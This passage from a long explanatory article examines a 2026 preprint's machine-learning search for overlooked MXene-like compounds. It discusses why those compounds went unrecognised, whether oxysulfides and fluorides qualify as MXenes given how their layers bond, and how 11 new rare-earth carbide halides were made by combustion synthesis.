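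| Original title in German or French | Rosén's remark about Germany hints at this | 7 |
| No experimental tag | The team gives this as a reason to search the literature | 6 or 7 |

The order of the letters in the old formulas cannot have been the main obstacle, because MXene researchers also missed compounds whose formulas were already in the MXene order. At least five of the 38 had such formulas in the titles of their first papers: Gd2CBr2, Gd2CF2, Ho2CF2, Gd2CCl2 and Zr2PTe2. Other old names and formulas do hide the resemblance. Chemists write gadolinium oxysulfide as Gd2O2S, which the preprint rearranges as Gd2SO2 to put sulfur in the X position. Corbett's group wrote M2Cl2C, and the abstract on yttrium monochloride gives the scandium compound as ScClC0.5, which has to be doubled before it looks like Sc2CCl2.

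Classification by structure did not help much either. Eckert and colleagues note that later crystallographers often name the Ce2O2S structure after a different compound, CaAl2Si2. Their list of nearly 50 compounds with this structure consists mostly of arsenides, phosphides and similar compounds, and contains no carbide halide. A listing based on the Crystallography Open Database, COD's *Structure 2310990*, classes Pu2O2S as two-dimensional, but the layer it identifies contains only plutonium and oxygen, whereas the Linköping team puts sulfur at the centre of the sheet. Even someone browsing for layered materials would therefore have seen a different layer. This difference also bears on whether the oxysulfides are MXenes at all.

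The habit of making MXenes by etching probably mattered more. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), the Ningbo team that made lanthanide MXenes without etching, explain in *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides* why etching had produced none. MAX phases made of a lanthanide, an A element and carbon are scarce. Chemists had instead made MAX phases in which a third of the metal atoms were lanthanides and the rest molybdenum, but etching these dissolved the lanthanide along with the aluminium and left molybdenum carbide with holes in it. A chemist who relied on etching would therefore never have made Gd2CF2.

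The timing fits this explanation, because MXene researchers began to use the old carbide halides when they started making MXenes without etching. In 2019 Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues made Y2CF2 by heating yttrium, yttrium fluoride and graphite together. They were still cautious about what to call it. Their preprint is titled *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a Crystalline Stack of MXene Sheets* (2019), but the title in *Chemistry of Materials* has "MXene-Like Sheets" instead.

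A preoccupation with titanium and its neighbours would explain why people overlooked gadolinium or holmium, but not zirconium, which sits directly below titanium in the periodic table and was already used in MXenes. Six of the 11 carbide and nitride halides contain scandium, yttrium or zirconium, all of which were already known in MXene chemistry, and the X elements in these six were not unusual either.

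Language barriers do little to explain why these compounds went unrecognised. Thirty of the 38 were first reported in papers with English titles, six in papers with German titles and one, Sc2O2S, in a paper with a French title. The first report of the remaining compound, Zr2SN2, cannot be traced from the preprint, which dates the compound to 2003 but cites a paper from 1969. The oxysulfides also had a French literature, including *The Oxysulfides Me2O2S of the Elements of the Rare Earth Group*, but English-speaking chemists could read Eick's work. Simon's group published in both German and English, and specialists had no trouble finding the German papers, which Druffel and colleagues cited along with Corbett's English ones.

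The division between fields is a better-supported explanation. Fang and colleagues cited Corbett's 1986 paper, yet wrote that "no attempt is reported on the lanthanide MXenes". That is true if only compounds called MXenes count, but Thomas Schleid and Gerd Meyer had published the structures of two compounds that the Ningbo team also made, Lu2CCl2 in 1987 and Gd2CCl2 in 1994. The 1987 and 1994 papers had English titles but appeared in specialist German journals of inorganic chemistry and crystallography, which MXene researchers may not have followed.

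Missing database tags explain little of this oversight. At least 31 of the 38 had a correct experimental tag, and nobody in the MXene field noticed those either. An experimental tag doesn't indicate that a compound resembles a MXene.

There was no MXene family before 2011, so these compounds could have been overlooked only between then and 2026. The etching route and the division between fields together explain reasonably well why the carbide and nitride halides went unrecognised during that time. The reason for the oxysulfides is probably simpler. Their X element is sulfur, which the standard definition excludes, so a MXene researcher who came across Gd2O2S would have had no reason to put it in the family until the Linköping team used a broader definition.

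### Four compounds that chemists recognised without the search

Four of the 50 compounds on the final list, all known from old records, had already been recognised as MXenes. Their histories give some idea of how far people could get without machine learning.

The first was niobium carbide sulfide, Nb2CS2. Herbert Boller and Kurt Hiebl reported it in 1992, as Nb2S2C, in a study of compounds made by adding metals such as iron and copper between its layers. In 2020 Kamysbayev, Filatov and colleagues in Dmitri Talapin's group in Chicago replaced the surface atoms of existing MXenes to see how this changed their properties, including superconductivity. One product, a niobium carbide with sulfur on its surfaces, was Boller and Hiebl's compound. The group had made it from another MXene, so they did not need to find the older compound first.

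The preprint dates the first synthesis of tantalum carbide sulfide, Ta2CS2, to 1970 and its rediscovery to 2022. The 2022 paper, by Majed, Kothakonda and colleagues, presented "transition metal carbo-chalcogenides" as a new family of two-dimensional materials (chalcogens are sulfur, selenium and tellurium). Michael Naguib, who had made the first MXene, was a co-author. The bulk tantalum compound was already known, so the novelty lay in treating it as a two-dimensional material. The paper's title gives the family its own name and does not call it a kind of MXene.

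The same line of work led to tantalum carbide selenide, Ta2CSe2, which Boller had described in 1993 in a paper on how the order of steps affects reactions between powders. In 2025 Loni, Majed and colleagues, again including Naguib, moved from sulfur to selenium while looking for a catalyst to produce hydrogen. Per Persson, a microscopist at Linköping, co-wrote the 2022 and 2025 papers and later the Treasure Chest preprint. At least one member of the Linköping team had therefore helped to recognise old compounds as two-dimensional materials before the search began, and this experience may have helped prompt it.

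Zirconium carbide chloride, Zr2CCl2, came from Corbett's 1986 paper. Talapin's group later made it while looking for a way to produce MXenes without MAX phases or hydrofluoric acid. *Direct synthesis and chemical vapor deposition of 2D carbide and nitride MXenes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes how they grew it by passing methane and zirconium chloride vapour over zirconium foil at 975 °C. They knew about the earlier work, since they credit Corbett's group with the syntheses on which Druffel and colleagues had based Y2CF2. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2023, the year the preprint gives for the rediscovery.

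The two groups made all four rediscoveries. Each had a practical reason to make a particular compound, so neither needed a classifier.

The real number of earlier recognitions is higher, because some compounds in the Treasure Chest had already been recognised as MXenes and do not belong there. Wang and colleagues also grew Zr2CBr2 and called it a MXene, but the preprint lists it as unrecognised. Fang and colleagues made Sc2CCl2, Y2CCl2, Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2 in 2024 and called them all MXenes. Their work began when they noticed that layered lanthanide halides look like a MXene without its carbon, as Xia and Huang describe it. This comparison needed no database search. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues cite the Ningbo preprint, but only for Er2CCl2.

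So at least five of the 38 had been called MXenes before August 2026. Removing those five leaves 33, the university's figure. The match may be chance, but it would fit a correction made in review. The Ningbo team's general formula also covers Gd2CBr2, although the team describes making a bromide only with erbium. If Gd2CBr2 counts as well, 32 remain.

Even without AI, Corbett's 1986 paper could have led researchers to several of these compounds. The preprint lists it as the source for six of the old compounds, and at least three groups of MXene researchers had found it by 2024. Yet Wang and colleagues, who cited the paper, wrote that nobody had yet made a nitride MXene with chlorine on its surfaces. The 1986 paper's title names such compounds, as M2Cl2N. The Linköping search found both the scandium and the zirconium versions.

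Fang and colleagues made a similar mistake with the lanthanides, so two capable teams had the right paper and each missed compounds closely related to the ones they were making. They were reading to solve a synthesis problem and had no particular reason to list every compound of the same shape. A systematic search is a better way to make that list, with or without machine learning.

### Forgotten, or only unlabelled?

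The oxysulfides, the largest group on the list, can hardly be called "forgotten", although the university's headline describes the materials as "hidden and forgotten".

Two of the Treasure Chest compounds have long been used as phosphors, materials that turn absorbed energy into light. If europium replaces a small share of the yttrium in Y2O2S, the crystal glows red when electrons strike it. This was the standard red phosphor in colour television tubes for decades. Gd2O2S with a little terbium glows green under X-rays, because its heavy gadolinium atoms absorb the rays well and the terbium turns the energy into visible light. Manufacturers have used it in the screens that intensify images on X-ray film and in flat digital detectors. Radiographers and engineers have therefore relied on these compounds without needing to call them MXenes.

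For Y2O2S, the preprint cites a 1969 paper by Yamamoto, Otomo and Kano on the light europium emits in the crystal. The paper deals with faint extra lines in the spectrum, which arise when two europium ions sit close together. Researchers do not usually begin studying a compound with such a fine detail, so others had almost certainly made Y2O2S before 1969. The years in the preprint are better read as the dates of the earliest reports the team found than as dates of discovery.

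The carbide halides have no comparable industrial use, and only a few solid-state chemists studied them. But those chemists kept citing one another, and their work was available to Druffel and colleagues when they wanted a new MXene in 2019, so "neglected" is a fairer word than "forgotten". The uranium and thorium nitrides from the 1960s may be closer to forgotten, though most laboratories have good reason to avoid handling radioactive metals.

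Most of the 38 compounds seem to have been known already, and needed only a comparison to be identified as MXenes. A compound is lost when people no longer know that it exists or how to make it, so recovering it adds to human knowledge. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues mostly call the compounds "overlooked" or "unrecognized", which is more careful wording than the headline's.

In Linköping University's announcement, Rosén complains that researchers sometimes "reinvent the wheel" and announce discoveries that somebody had already made, for example in Germany in the 1970s. The example does not fit this list very well, because the only one of the 38 compounds from that decade is Sc2O2S, from a French-language paper of 1978, and the German contributions begin in 1985. The general point holds, and to a small extent it also applies to the Treasure Chest, since others had already recognised at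 least five of its compounds.

The MXene label could still be useful for a well-known material. Phosphor makers already know how to produce Gd2O2S in quantity and how to replace some of its metal atoms with others, and MXene researchers can start from their methods. Nobody has that kind of experience with Gd2CF2, about which much less had been published before the Linköping work.

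## Do the rediscovered compounds count as MXenes?

All 38 compounds in the August preprint have the layer order the team searched for, but at most 11 meet the usual definition of a MXene, and five of those qualify only if the definition includes lanthanides. The 16 oxysulfides may not even contain separate sheets, because strong bonds cross what the team treats as the gap between them.

| Class, August 2026 preprint | Number | Middle atom (X) | Surface atom (T) | Example |
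|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbide halides | 9 | carbon | fluorine, chlorine or bromine | Gd2CBr2 |
| Nitride chlorides | 2 | nitrogen | chlorine | Zr2NCl2 |
| Oxysulfides | 16 | sulfur | oxygen | Gd2SO2 |
| Nitrides with another element in the middle | 6 | sulfur, phosphorus or oxygen | nitrogen | U2SN2 |
| Phosphide halides | 3 | phosphorus | bromine or iodine | La2PI2 |
| Phosphide tellurides | 2 | phosphorus | tellurium | Zr2PTe2 |

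The six compounds in the fourth row contain nitrogen, but the team places it on the surface of the sheet, where a MXene has its terminations. Four of the six contain thorium or uranium.

### Chemistry or structure

MXenes are usually defined mainly by their chemistry, as an early transition metal with carbon or nitrogen. That definition has never been completely rigid. Anasori and Naguib note that in 2022 researchers confirmed oxygen in some of the X positions of MXenes, at up to 30 atomic per cent. But that oxygen replaced only part of the carbon or nitrogen, and a sheet with only sulfur in the middle is a much bigger departure.

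Johanna Rosén, who led the Linköping work, has used the narrower definition herself. The 2021 review she co-wrote, *The world of two-dimensional carbides and nitrides (MXenes)*, describes MXenes as carbides and nitrides of transition metals, made by etching strongly bonded layered solids. The abstract of the August preprint still opens with transition-metal carbides and nitrides, but the body uses the structural definition, based on slabs that would separate into M2XT2 sheets. In its October announcement, Linköping University said that basic MXenes combine a metal with carbon or nitrogen, but that their structure matters most.

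*A Panoramic View of MXenes via an Atomic Coordination-Based Design Strategy* (2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the chemistry fixed and letting the structure vary. It calculates what happens when the atoms in transition-metal carbides and nitrides have different arrangements of neighbours, drawn from four types of bulk crystal, and calls all the results MXene phases. A carbide with an unusual arrangement could therefore be a MXene in this paper's sense but not in the Linköping team's, while Gd2O2S would be one only in the Linköping team's sense.

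There seems to be no official definition that would settle the matter. Chemists have naming schemes, but these classify MXenes rather than determine which compounds are MXenes. Biby and Musgrave, for example, give each MXene a letter for the way its metals are ordered, a number for its thickness and the symbols of its elements. The scandium carbide with ordered gaps among its metal atoms becomes v1-ScC. One could write the core of gadolinium oxysulfide as m1-GdS in this scheme, but that would not make it a MXene. Biby and Musgrave allow only carbon and nitrogen as X, with 13 metals from scandium to tungsten and no lanthanides.

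Six of the 38 compounds meet the strict chemical definition: Sc2CCl2, Y2CCl2, Y2CBr2, Zr2CBr2, Sc2NCl2 and Zr2NCl2. Extending the definition to lanthanides adds the three gadolinium carbides, Ho2CF2 and Lu2CCl2. This seems reasonable, since these compounds closely resemble their yttrium counterparts and the Ningbo team had already called its own lanthanide carbides MXenes.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they claim. They call the 38 compounds "MXene analogues", "MXene-like candidates" and multilayer MXenes, and near the end they count all of them as new members of the MXene family. "Analogues" suits the whole list better than "members".

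The classifier's scores don't help decide whether the compounds count as MXenes. Every oxysulfide scored higher than every carbide fluoride. The lowest-scoring oxysulfide (scandium) got 0.888, and the highest-scoring carbide fluoride (gadolinium) got 0.874. Cerium oxysulfide ties with Zr2NCl2 for the highest score in the Treasure Chest, 0.988. The program used symmetry, density and the distances between atoms, but none of its descriptors measured how strongly the atoms hold together.

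### What holds the layers together

In a multilayer MXene, the bonds within each sheet should be much stronger than the attraction between sheets. Without that difference, the sheets are only a way of drawing the crystal, since any crystal can be divided into layers on paper.

The carbide chlorides pass this test easily. In Y2CCl2, each chlorine atom bonds to three yttrium atoms in its own sheet, each 2.755 ångströms away. The nearest yttrium in the next sheet is 4.770 ångströms away, much too far for a bond, so only van der Waals attraction holds the sheets together. *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a 3D Crystalline Stack of MXene-Like Sheets*, a 2019 study by Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues of a related fluoride, reports these distances.

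The bromides should qualify too. In Ho2CBr2, one of the team's new compounds, facing bromine layers are 3.22 ångströms apart. That distance is longer than a bond between holmium and bromine, and the holmium atoms on the far side are farther still, behind their own bromine layer, so a bromine atom cannot bond across the gap. Gd2CBr2 and Y2CBr2 have the same kind of sheet and very probably the same weak bonding between sheets.

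Fluorine's smaller size makes a difference. Druffel and colleagues made Y2CF2 in a sealed tantalum capsule at 1,240 °C over three days. The green crystals were too small and intergrown for the usual single-crystal measurement, so the researchers worked out the structure from X-ray measurements on powder. A computer search of about 400 candidate structures for the one with the lowest energy gave the same arrangement.

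In that structure, each fluorine atom has four yttrium neighbours. Three are in its own sheet, 2.408 ångströms away, and the fourth is in the next sheet, only slightly further away at 2.447 ångströms. The fluorine therefore bonds to both sheets through the attraction between its negative charge and the yttrium's positive charge.

To measure what this does to the stack, Druffel and colleagues calculated the binding energy, the energy needed to pull neighbouring layers apart, for each square metre of layer:

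| Crystal | Binding energy between layers, joules per square metre |
|---|---|
| Y2CCl2 | 0.14 |
| Graphite | 0.34 |
| Y2CF2 | 0.90 |
| Ca2N | 1.11 |

The fluoride holds together more than six times as strongly as the chloride, although both have the same layer order and symmetry. Druffel and colleagues concluded that ionic bonds hold the layers of Y2CF2 together, "unlike MXenes".

They still had a good reason to call the sheets MXene-like. The fluorine atoms hold their electrons tightly, so electrons in one yttrium carbide layer hardly interact with those in the next. In the calculated band structure, which gives the energies electrons can have as they move in different directions, the relevant energies barely change in the direction from one sheet to the next. Y2CF2 is therefore bonded as a three-dimensional crystal, but its electrons behave almost as they would in a stack of separate sheets,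 so the published title is accurate in using both "3D" and "MXene-Like".

The Linköping preprint does not make this distinction. It lists Y2CF2 among eight compounds that their discoverers described as MXenes, but it cites the paper with "MXene-Like" in the title. The team writes of "weakly interacting interlayer regions" and a van der Waals gap in Tm2CF2, which has the same structure, but the calculation for Y2CF2 suggests otherwise. The same doubt applies to Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2 on the old list, which Druffel and colleagues identified as having the Y2CF2 structure, and to five of the 11 new compounds, which are also fluorides.

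### The oxysulfides

An oxysulfide such as Nd2O2S has the same layer arrangement and symmetry as Y2CF2. Its layers run oxygen, neodymium, sulfur, neodymium, oxygen, with sulfur where Y2CF2 has carbon. A program that compares geometry would therefore group the two together.

Chemists who study oxysulfides divide the structure into layers differently. *Metal Oxysulfides* (Larquet and Carenco, 2020) describes positively charged slabs of metal oxide alternating with negatively charged sheets of sulfur. Each metal atom bonds to four oxygen atoms, at distances of 2.2 to 2.5 ångströms, and to three sulfur atoms, at a little under 3 ångströms. In this description, the two oxygen layers are inside a slab and the sulfur lies between slabs. The Linköping team instead places the sulfur inside the sheet and an empty gap between the oxygen layers.

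Recent measurements support the older description. Ferrenti, Khoroshun and colleagues (2026), in *Rare-earth oxysulfides RE2O2S as model mixed-anion frustrated magnets*, made nearly the whole lanthanide series and measured the structures with X-rays. The distances between metal atoms in neighbouring layers show how the oxysulfide differs from the fluoride:

| Shortest distance between metal atoms, in ångströms | Y2CF2 | Nd2O2S |
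|---|---|---|
| Across the middle layer (X) | 3.43, through carbon | 4.42, through sulfur |
| Across the supposed gap (T) | 4.17, through fluorine | 3.77, through oxygen |

In Y2CF2 the metal layers are closer together where the carbon is, as expected of a MXene, but in Nd2O2S they are closer together across the supposed gap. These distances would not prove much alone, because sulfur is a large atom and would push the metal layers apart anyway. Combined with the four metal–oxygen bonds, some of which must cross the supposed gap, they are convincing evidence that the gap is the middle of a strongly bonded slab.

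The way oxysulfides react also fits this. Larquet and Carenco explain that when chemists began adding a second metal to lanthanide oxysulfides in the 1980s, the easiest way was to put it in the sulfur layer, which produced alternating sheets of lanthanide oxide and metal sulfide. *Design of metastable oxychalcogenide phases by topochemical (de)intercalation of sulfur in La2O2S2* describes a related compound with pairs of sulfur atoms between its lanthanum oxide layers. Removing one sulfur from each pair gives a form of La2O2S that keeps those layers. The evidence is indirect because the Linköping list has a different form of La2O2S, but here too the metal and oxygen stay together while sulfur is added or removed.

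Ferrenti and colleagues found something similar within Nd2O2S itself when they compared samples made in three ways. Disorder was concentrated at the sulfur positions, probably because oxygen had taken some of them. Under the Linköping definition, this would mean that some of the surface element had moved into the middle of the sheet.

The oxysulfides are still not fully three-dimensional. Ferrenti and colleagues place them between the oxide Nd2O3 and KNdO2, a compound with widely separated layers. The distance between metal atoms in neighbouring slabs is 3.72 ångströms in the oxide, 4.42 in the oxysulfide and 7.51 in KNdO2, so the oxysulfide's spacing is much closer to the oxide's.

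Nd2O3 is an awkward case for a definition based on the order of layers, because few chemists would want a definition that comes so close to including an ordinary oxide. The oxysulfide has the same structure as Nd2O3, with sulfur in place of one oxygen in three. The oxide's layers therefore run oxygen, neodymium, oxygen, neodymium, oxygen, and it fails to qualify as a multilayer MXene only because the team's definition requires three different elements.

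The oxysulfides also seem to fail the team's own definition, which requires that delamination would yield M2XT2 sheets. To form those sheets, an oxysulfide would have to break metal–oxygen bonds. If it split at all, it would more likely split at the sulfur layer, leaving sheets of metal oxide. Nobody seems to have published a binding energy for the oxysulfides, though it would be easy to calculate. It is probably well above the 0.90 joules per square metre for Y2CF2, because oxygen carries twice the charge of fluorine in these crystals.

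The six nitrides in the table probably have the same problem. The 1969 paper on the uranium and thorium compounds gives the formula as U2N2X, with the metal and nitrogen together. In Hf2SN2, sulfur also sits between layers of hafnium nitride and links them. The phosphide halides and phosphide tellurides look more promising because their outer atoms are bromine, iodine or tellurium, which are large and tend to leave a wide, weakly bonded gap between the sheets. They are not carbides or nitrides, but structurally they may be closer to Gd2CBr2 than the fluorides are.

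### Has anyone separated the sheets?

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues do not report trying to delaminate any of the compounds they made or listed. Druffel and colleagues did not separate Y2CF2 into layers either, though they thought it might be possible.

The prospects for separating the layers of the chlorides and bromides are good. Y2CCl2 takes less than half as much energy to pull apart as graphite, which people can peel with adhesive tape. Corbett's group also put alkali metals between the layers of carbon-containing yttrium chlorides. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues point to experiments on other MXenes in which replacing surface fluorine with bromine widened the gap between the layers and made them easier to separate.

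The fluorides would be harder to separate into layers, but their strong binding does not rule it out. Ca2N holds together more strongly than Y2CF2, and researchers have split it into thin flakes. The first MXene also came from a strongly bonded crystal, Ti3AlC2, although acid had to remove a whole layer of atoms. These examples support treating a strongly bonded compound as a possible parent of a MXene, but they are a poor reason to call it a MXene already, since nobody calls Ti3AlC2 one.

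Air and water could be a more serious obstacle than binding. Druffel and colleagues found that the surface of Y2CF2 partly turned into yttrium carbonate after a week in air. Even a protected sample oxidised at the surface during the few moments it took to move it into the instrument. The inside of the crystals survived for at least four weeks, but a single sheet has no inside, so a reaction that only damages the surface of a crystal could destroy a sheet. Druffel and colleagues suggested separating the sheets without water or oxygen, which would rule out the convenient water-based methods used for titanium carbide.

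### What hangs on the label

A broad definition can lead chemists to useful work they would otherwise miss. Dmitri Talapin's group at the University of Chicago drew on Corbett's old work. In the university's *Research unveils new way to make futuristic 2D materials*, Talapin presents this as evidence of the value of exploratory research done without an application in mind. If the MXene label had covered Corbett's compounds from 2011 on, somebody might have made the connection sooner.

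The Linköping team makes a similar argument about sulfur and phosphorus. Earlier attempts to build these elements into the core of titanium MXenes mostly left them on the surface. The Treasure Chest suggests trying again with rare-earth metals, which might hold the sulfur or phosphorus in the core. The idea is sensible for phosphorus, given the phosphide halides, but the oxysulfides support it less well for sulfur because their sulfur sits between slabs of metal oxide.

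So far the team has remade five of the old compounds and made 11 new ones, and all 16 are carbide halides. It could have chosen the same experiments from the nine carbide halides on the list, without using a broader definition that counts oxysulfides as MXenes.

The main argument against the broad definition is that people expect a MXene to have properties such as high conductivity and room for ions between the flakes. Gd2O2S, which manufacturers value as a phosphor, is an electrical insulator and has no known weak gap for ions to enter. Someone who read that it was a MXene and tried it as a battery electrode would probably be disappointed. Adding 16 oxysulfides to a small set of MXene training data could also train a machine-learning program on the wrong kind of bonding.

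Separate names would avoid most of this. The tantalum and niobium compounds with sulfur on their surfaces already have one, "transition metal carbo-chalcogenides", and "MXene analogue" would suit the phosphide halides and tellurides. The carbide and nitride chlorides and bromides should be called MXenes, and the carbide fluorides are a borderline case. The oxysulfides are better called oxysulfides.

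The choice makes a large difference to the number of discoveries:

| Requirement | Old compounds, of 38 | New compounds, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the order T, M, X, M, T | 38 | 11 |
| Carbon or nitrogen as X | 11 | 11 |
| Carbon or nitrogen as X, and a chloride or bromide with a probably weak gap | 9 | 6 |
| Carbon or nitrogen as X, and an early transition metal as M | 6 | 0 |
| Separated into sheets by the team | 0 | 0 |

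The preprint's claimed 49 additions to the family fall to 22 if X has to be carbon or nitrogen, and to 15 if the gap also has to be weak. Downes and colleagues don't count compounds separately if they differ only in their surface atoms, and by that rule the 11 old carbides and nitrides become eight.

A broad definition applied consistently would make the list longer. Larquet and Carenco note that plutonium, neptunium, americium, curium, berkelium and californium all form oxysulfides with the same structure as the lanthanide ones. If Gd2O2S counts as a MXene, then these oxysulfides do too, but the team's search allowed plutonium and not the other five metals.

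Even by the university's count of 33, most of the compounds are not carbides or nitrides. If all 11 carbides and nitrides are among the 33, the other 22 have something else in the middle of the sheet. If the team reached 33 by dropping the five compounds that others had already called MXenes, all of which are carbides, only six of the 33 have carbon or nitrogen as X.

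## How were the 11 new MXenes made, and what are they like?

The team made the new MXenes by combustion. It mixed a rare-earth metal with a compound of carbon and a halogen, then ignited the mixture with a hot coil, and the heat of the reaction kept it going. The products appear to be semiconductors, whereas most MXenes conduct like metals. Calculations suggest that they also become magnetic when very cold, but the August preprint includes no magnetic measurements of the new powders.

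### From the old list to 17 compounds

To choose what to make, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues checked which combinations of elements the classifier most consistently accepted as MXene-like. Rare-earth carbides with halogens on their surfaces looked most promising. The Treasure Chest supported this choice, since eight of its nine carbide halides contain a rare-earth metal.

Those eight cover only scandium, yttrium, gadolinium, holmium and lutetium, so the team had to reason by analogy from those metals. Rare-earth metals behave much alike in compounds. Nearly all give up three electrons, and their atoms shrink gradually along the row from lanthanum to lutetium. Terbium falls between gadolinium and holmium, and thulium between holmium and lutetium, so both were fairly safe guesses. Praseodymium, neodymium and samarium were riskier because their atoms are larger than those of any metal in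 the old carbide halides.

The team made 17 compounds, first three of yttrium and then a fluoride and a bromide of each of seven lanthanides. Six of the 17 were already known. The years below are those of the earliest reports the preprint lists.

| Metal | Fluoride | Bromide | Chloride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | known, 2019 | known, 1995 | known, 1986 |
| Gadolinium | known, 1991 | known, 1985 | not made by the team |
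| Holmium | known, 1992 | new | not made by the team |
| Praseodymium, neodymium, samarium, terbium, thulium | new | new | not made by the team |

"New" here means the team knew of no earlier report. One of the 11 could still turn up in an old journal, since the other compounds had escaped notice.

### Igniting yttrium and PTFE

The method is called self-propagating high-temperature synthesis, or SHS. A chemist packs together powders that give off a lot of heat when they react, then ignites them at one spot. The heat sets off the neighbouring powder, and the reaction spreads through the mixture until the ingredients run out, much as a sparkler burns. Soviet chemists developed the method in the late 1960s, and manufacturers have since used it to make carbides and other hard materials.

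The team's Estonian members already had experience with SHS. A 2026 review from their university in Tallinn, *Self-Propagating High-Temperature Synthesis as an Enabling Route for High-Entropy MAX Phases*, covers its use for MAX phases that mix several metals. *Rapid and scalable combustion synthesis of (Mo2/3Y1/3)2AlC i-MAX* describes how the Linköping and Tallinn groups had used SHS to make a MAX phase containing molybdenum and yttrium in one minute. A chemist still has to etch that crystal to get a MXene, whereas combustion in the new work produces the layered carbide directly.

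For Y2CF2, the ingredients are yttrium and polytetrafluoroethylene (PTFE), the polymer sold as Teflon. PTFE is a long chain of C2F4 units, so it has two fluorine atoms for every carbon atom, which is also the ratio in Y2CF2. For one unit of the chain, the reaction is:

4 Y + C2F4 → 2 Y2CF2

In principle every atom ends up in the product, and no layer of aluminium is left to dissolve. The equation calls for about 3.6 grams of yttrium per gram of PTFE. The reaction then runs as follows:

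1. An electric current heats a tungsten coil for about five seconds, and the coil heats the mixture next to it.
2. At 300 to 400 °C, the PTFE chains come apart into C2F4 gas.
3. At about 660 °C, the gas breaks up into reactive fragments, each with one carbon atom and one to three fluorine atoms.
4. The yttrium reacts with the fragments and gives off enough heat to keep the front moving. The team measured a temperature of 1,740 kelvin, or about 1,470 °C.
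5. The product cools to a solid green pellet. The whole process takes about five minutes, including cooling to room temperature.

Linköping University says that the team made its MXenes "without external heating in just a few seconds". The five seconds of ignition, or the burning itself, would fit that description, while the preprint's five minutes cover the full run. Neither figure includes weighing and mixing the ingredients. The coil also supplies external heat, though only briefly. The method is still far quicker than the three days Druffel and colleagues needed for the same compound. The university calls it "completely new", but the preprint says only that nobody had applied this route to MXenes before, which is more accurate.

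The measured temperature was 113 kelvin higher than the 1,627 kelvin the team had calculated for a reaction that loses no heat. This is surprising because a real mixture always loses some heat and should burn cooler. Some of the yttrium combined with fluorine alone to form yttrium fluoride, YF3, and this side reaction releases a great deal of heat, which may explain the difference. The calculation may also be off, because Y2CF2 has been little studied and its heat of formation is hard to know precisely.

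Yttrium fluoride was also the main obstacle to a pure product. Yttrium readily gives up three electrons, which three fluorine atoms can take without any carbon. When the ingredients were mixed in the exact ratio of the equation, only about 60 per cent of the product was Y2CF2. Adding extra carbon favoured the yttrium carbide slabs over the fluoride and raised that share to about 90 per cent.

Both percentages come from Rietveld refinement, in which a computer fits the calculated X-ray patterns of several crystals to the measured pattern to estimate how much of each crystal the sample contains. The method normally counts only crystalline material. If some of the extra carbon stayed behind as soot, the estimate would leave it out, and the pellet would be less pure than estimated.

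### Bromides, a chloride and thulium

PTFE contains no bromine or chlorine, so the team replaced it with small molecules of carbon and the halogen it needed. These molecules have too little carbon for the product, so the team added elemental carbon.

| Product | Reaction | Measured temperature | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2CF2 | 4 Y + C2F4 → 2 Y2CF2 | 1,740 K | about 60%; about 90% with extra carbon |
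| Y2CBr2 | 4 Y + CBr4 + C → 2 Y2CBr2 | 2,362 K, in a pressed pellet | about 45% in a pellet; over 85% as loose powder |
| Y2CCl2 | 6 Y + C2Cl6 + C → 3 Y2CCl2 | no figure | "high", without a figure |
| Tm2CF2 | 4 Tm + C2F4 → 2 Tm2CF2 | no figure | about 54% |

The bromide was harder to control. Carbon tetrabromide (CBr4) melts at 94 °C and breaks down at about 190 °C, so it releases its bromine early and all at once. In a pressed pellet, the reaction was so violent that bromine escaped, and less than half of the product was Y2CBr2. The team got a much better result by burning the mixture as loose powder in a lidded, graphite-lined crucible, which slowed the reaction and kept the bromine in.

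A recipe that works for yttrium does not automatically work for thulium. Only 54 per cent of the thulium sample was Tm2CF2, and the team identified the rest as thulium carbide, Tm2C3, and thulium fluoride, TmF3. Much of the carbon and fluorine had therefore reacted with the metal separately. This purity is enough to show that Tm2CF2 exists, but it makes measurements that average over the whole powder harder to trust.

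### Checking the structure

The evidence that the team made these compounds is good. X-ray patterns fitted the expected structure and gave the size of its repeating unit. Electron microscope images show the layers of several compounds side-on, including the new Pr2CBr2, Ho2CBr2 and Tm2CF2. In the bromides, bromine atoms are visible on both faces of each sheet. Fluorine is much lighter and shows up poorly beside a heavy metal, so the evidence for the fluorides comes more from the X-ray patterns and from chemical analysis, which found about one fluorine atom per metal atom.

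The team also compared its measurements with density functional theory (DFT) calculations. One comparison used Raman spectroscopy, which measures how a sample's vibrating atoms shift the colour of scattered laser light. The pattern of shifts helps identify a compound, and the team calculated this pattern for every compound it studied.

| Quantity | Compound | Measured | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
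| Height of the repeating unit, ångströms | Y2CF2 | 6.29 | 6.35 |
| Height of the repeating unit, ångströms | Tm2CF2 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| Strongest Raman peak, per centimetre | Y2CF2 | 254 | 245 |
| Band gap, electronvolts | Y2CF2 | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| Band gap, electronvolts | Tm2CF2 | 2.07 | 2.02 |

The real Y2CF2 crystal is slightly flatter than the calculated one, so its yttrium–fluorine bonds are a little stiffer and vibrate faster. This explains the small mismatch in the Raman peak.

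Replacing fluorine with bromine changes the crystal much more than replacing one lanthanide with another. The repeating unit of Ho2CBr2 is 3.44 ångströms taller than that of Ho2CF2. About half of this comes from the wider gap between the sheets, and the rest comes from thicker sheets, because bromine is a bigger atom and sits farther from the metal.

### Why they are semiconductors

A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and metals have none. The team estimated the gaps of its powders from the colours of light they absorb. For Y2CF2 it got 2.09 electronvolts, close to both its own calculation and the 1.9 that Druffel and colleagues had reported. It attributes the difference to impurities, defects and the uncertainty of estimating a gap from an absorption curve. The estimate for the thulium sample agrees even better with theory, but barely half of that sample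 was Tm2CF2, so the agreement may be partly luck.

These compounds have a gap because no electrons are left free to carry current. In Y2CF2, the two yttrium atoms give up three electrons each, and carbon takes four of the six and each fluorine takes one. Titanium has four outer electrons, so in Ti2CCl2 two of the eight are left over, and the compound is a metal. In calculations by Fang and colleagues, the Ningbo team, chlorine likewise removes all the mobile electrons from the lanthanide carbides but not from those of titanium or niobium.

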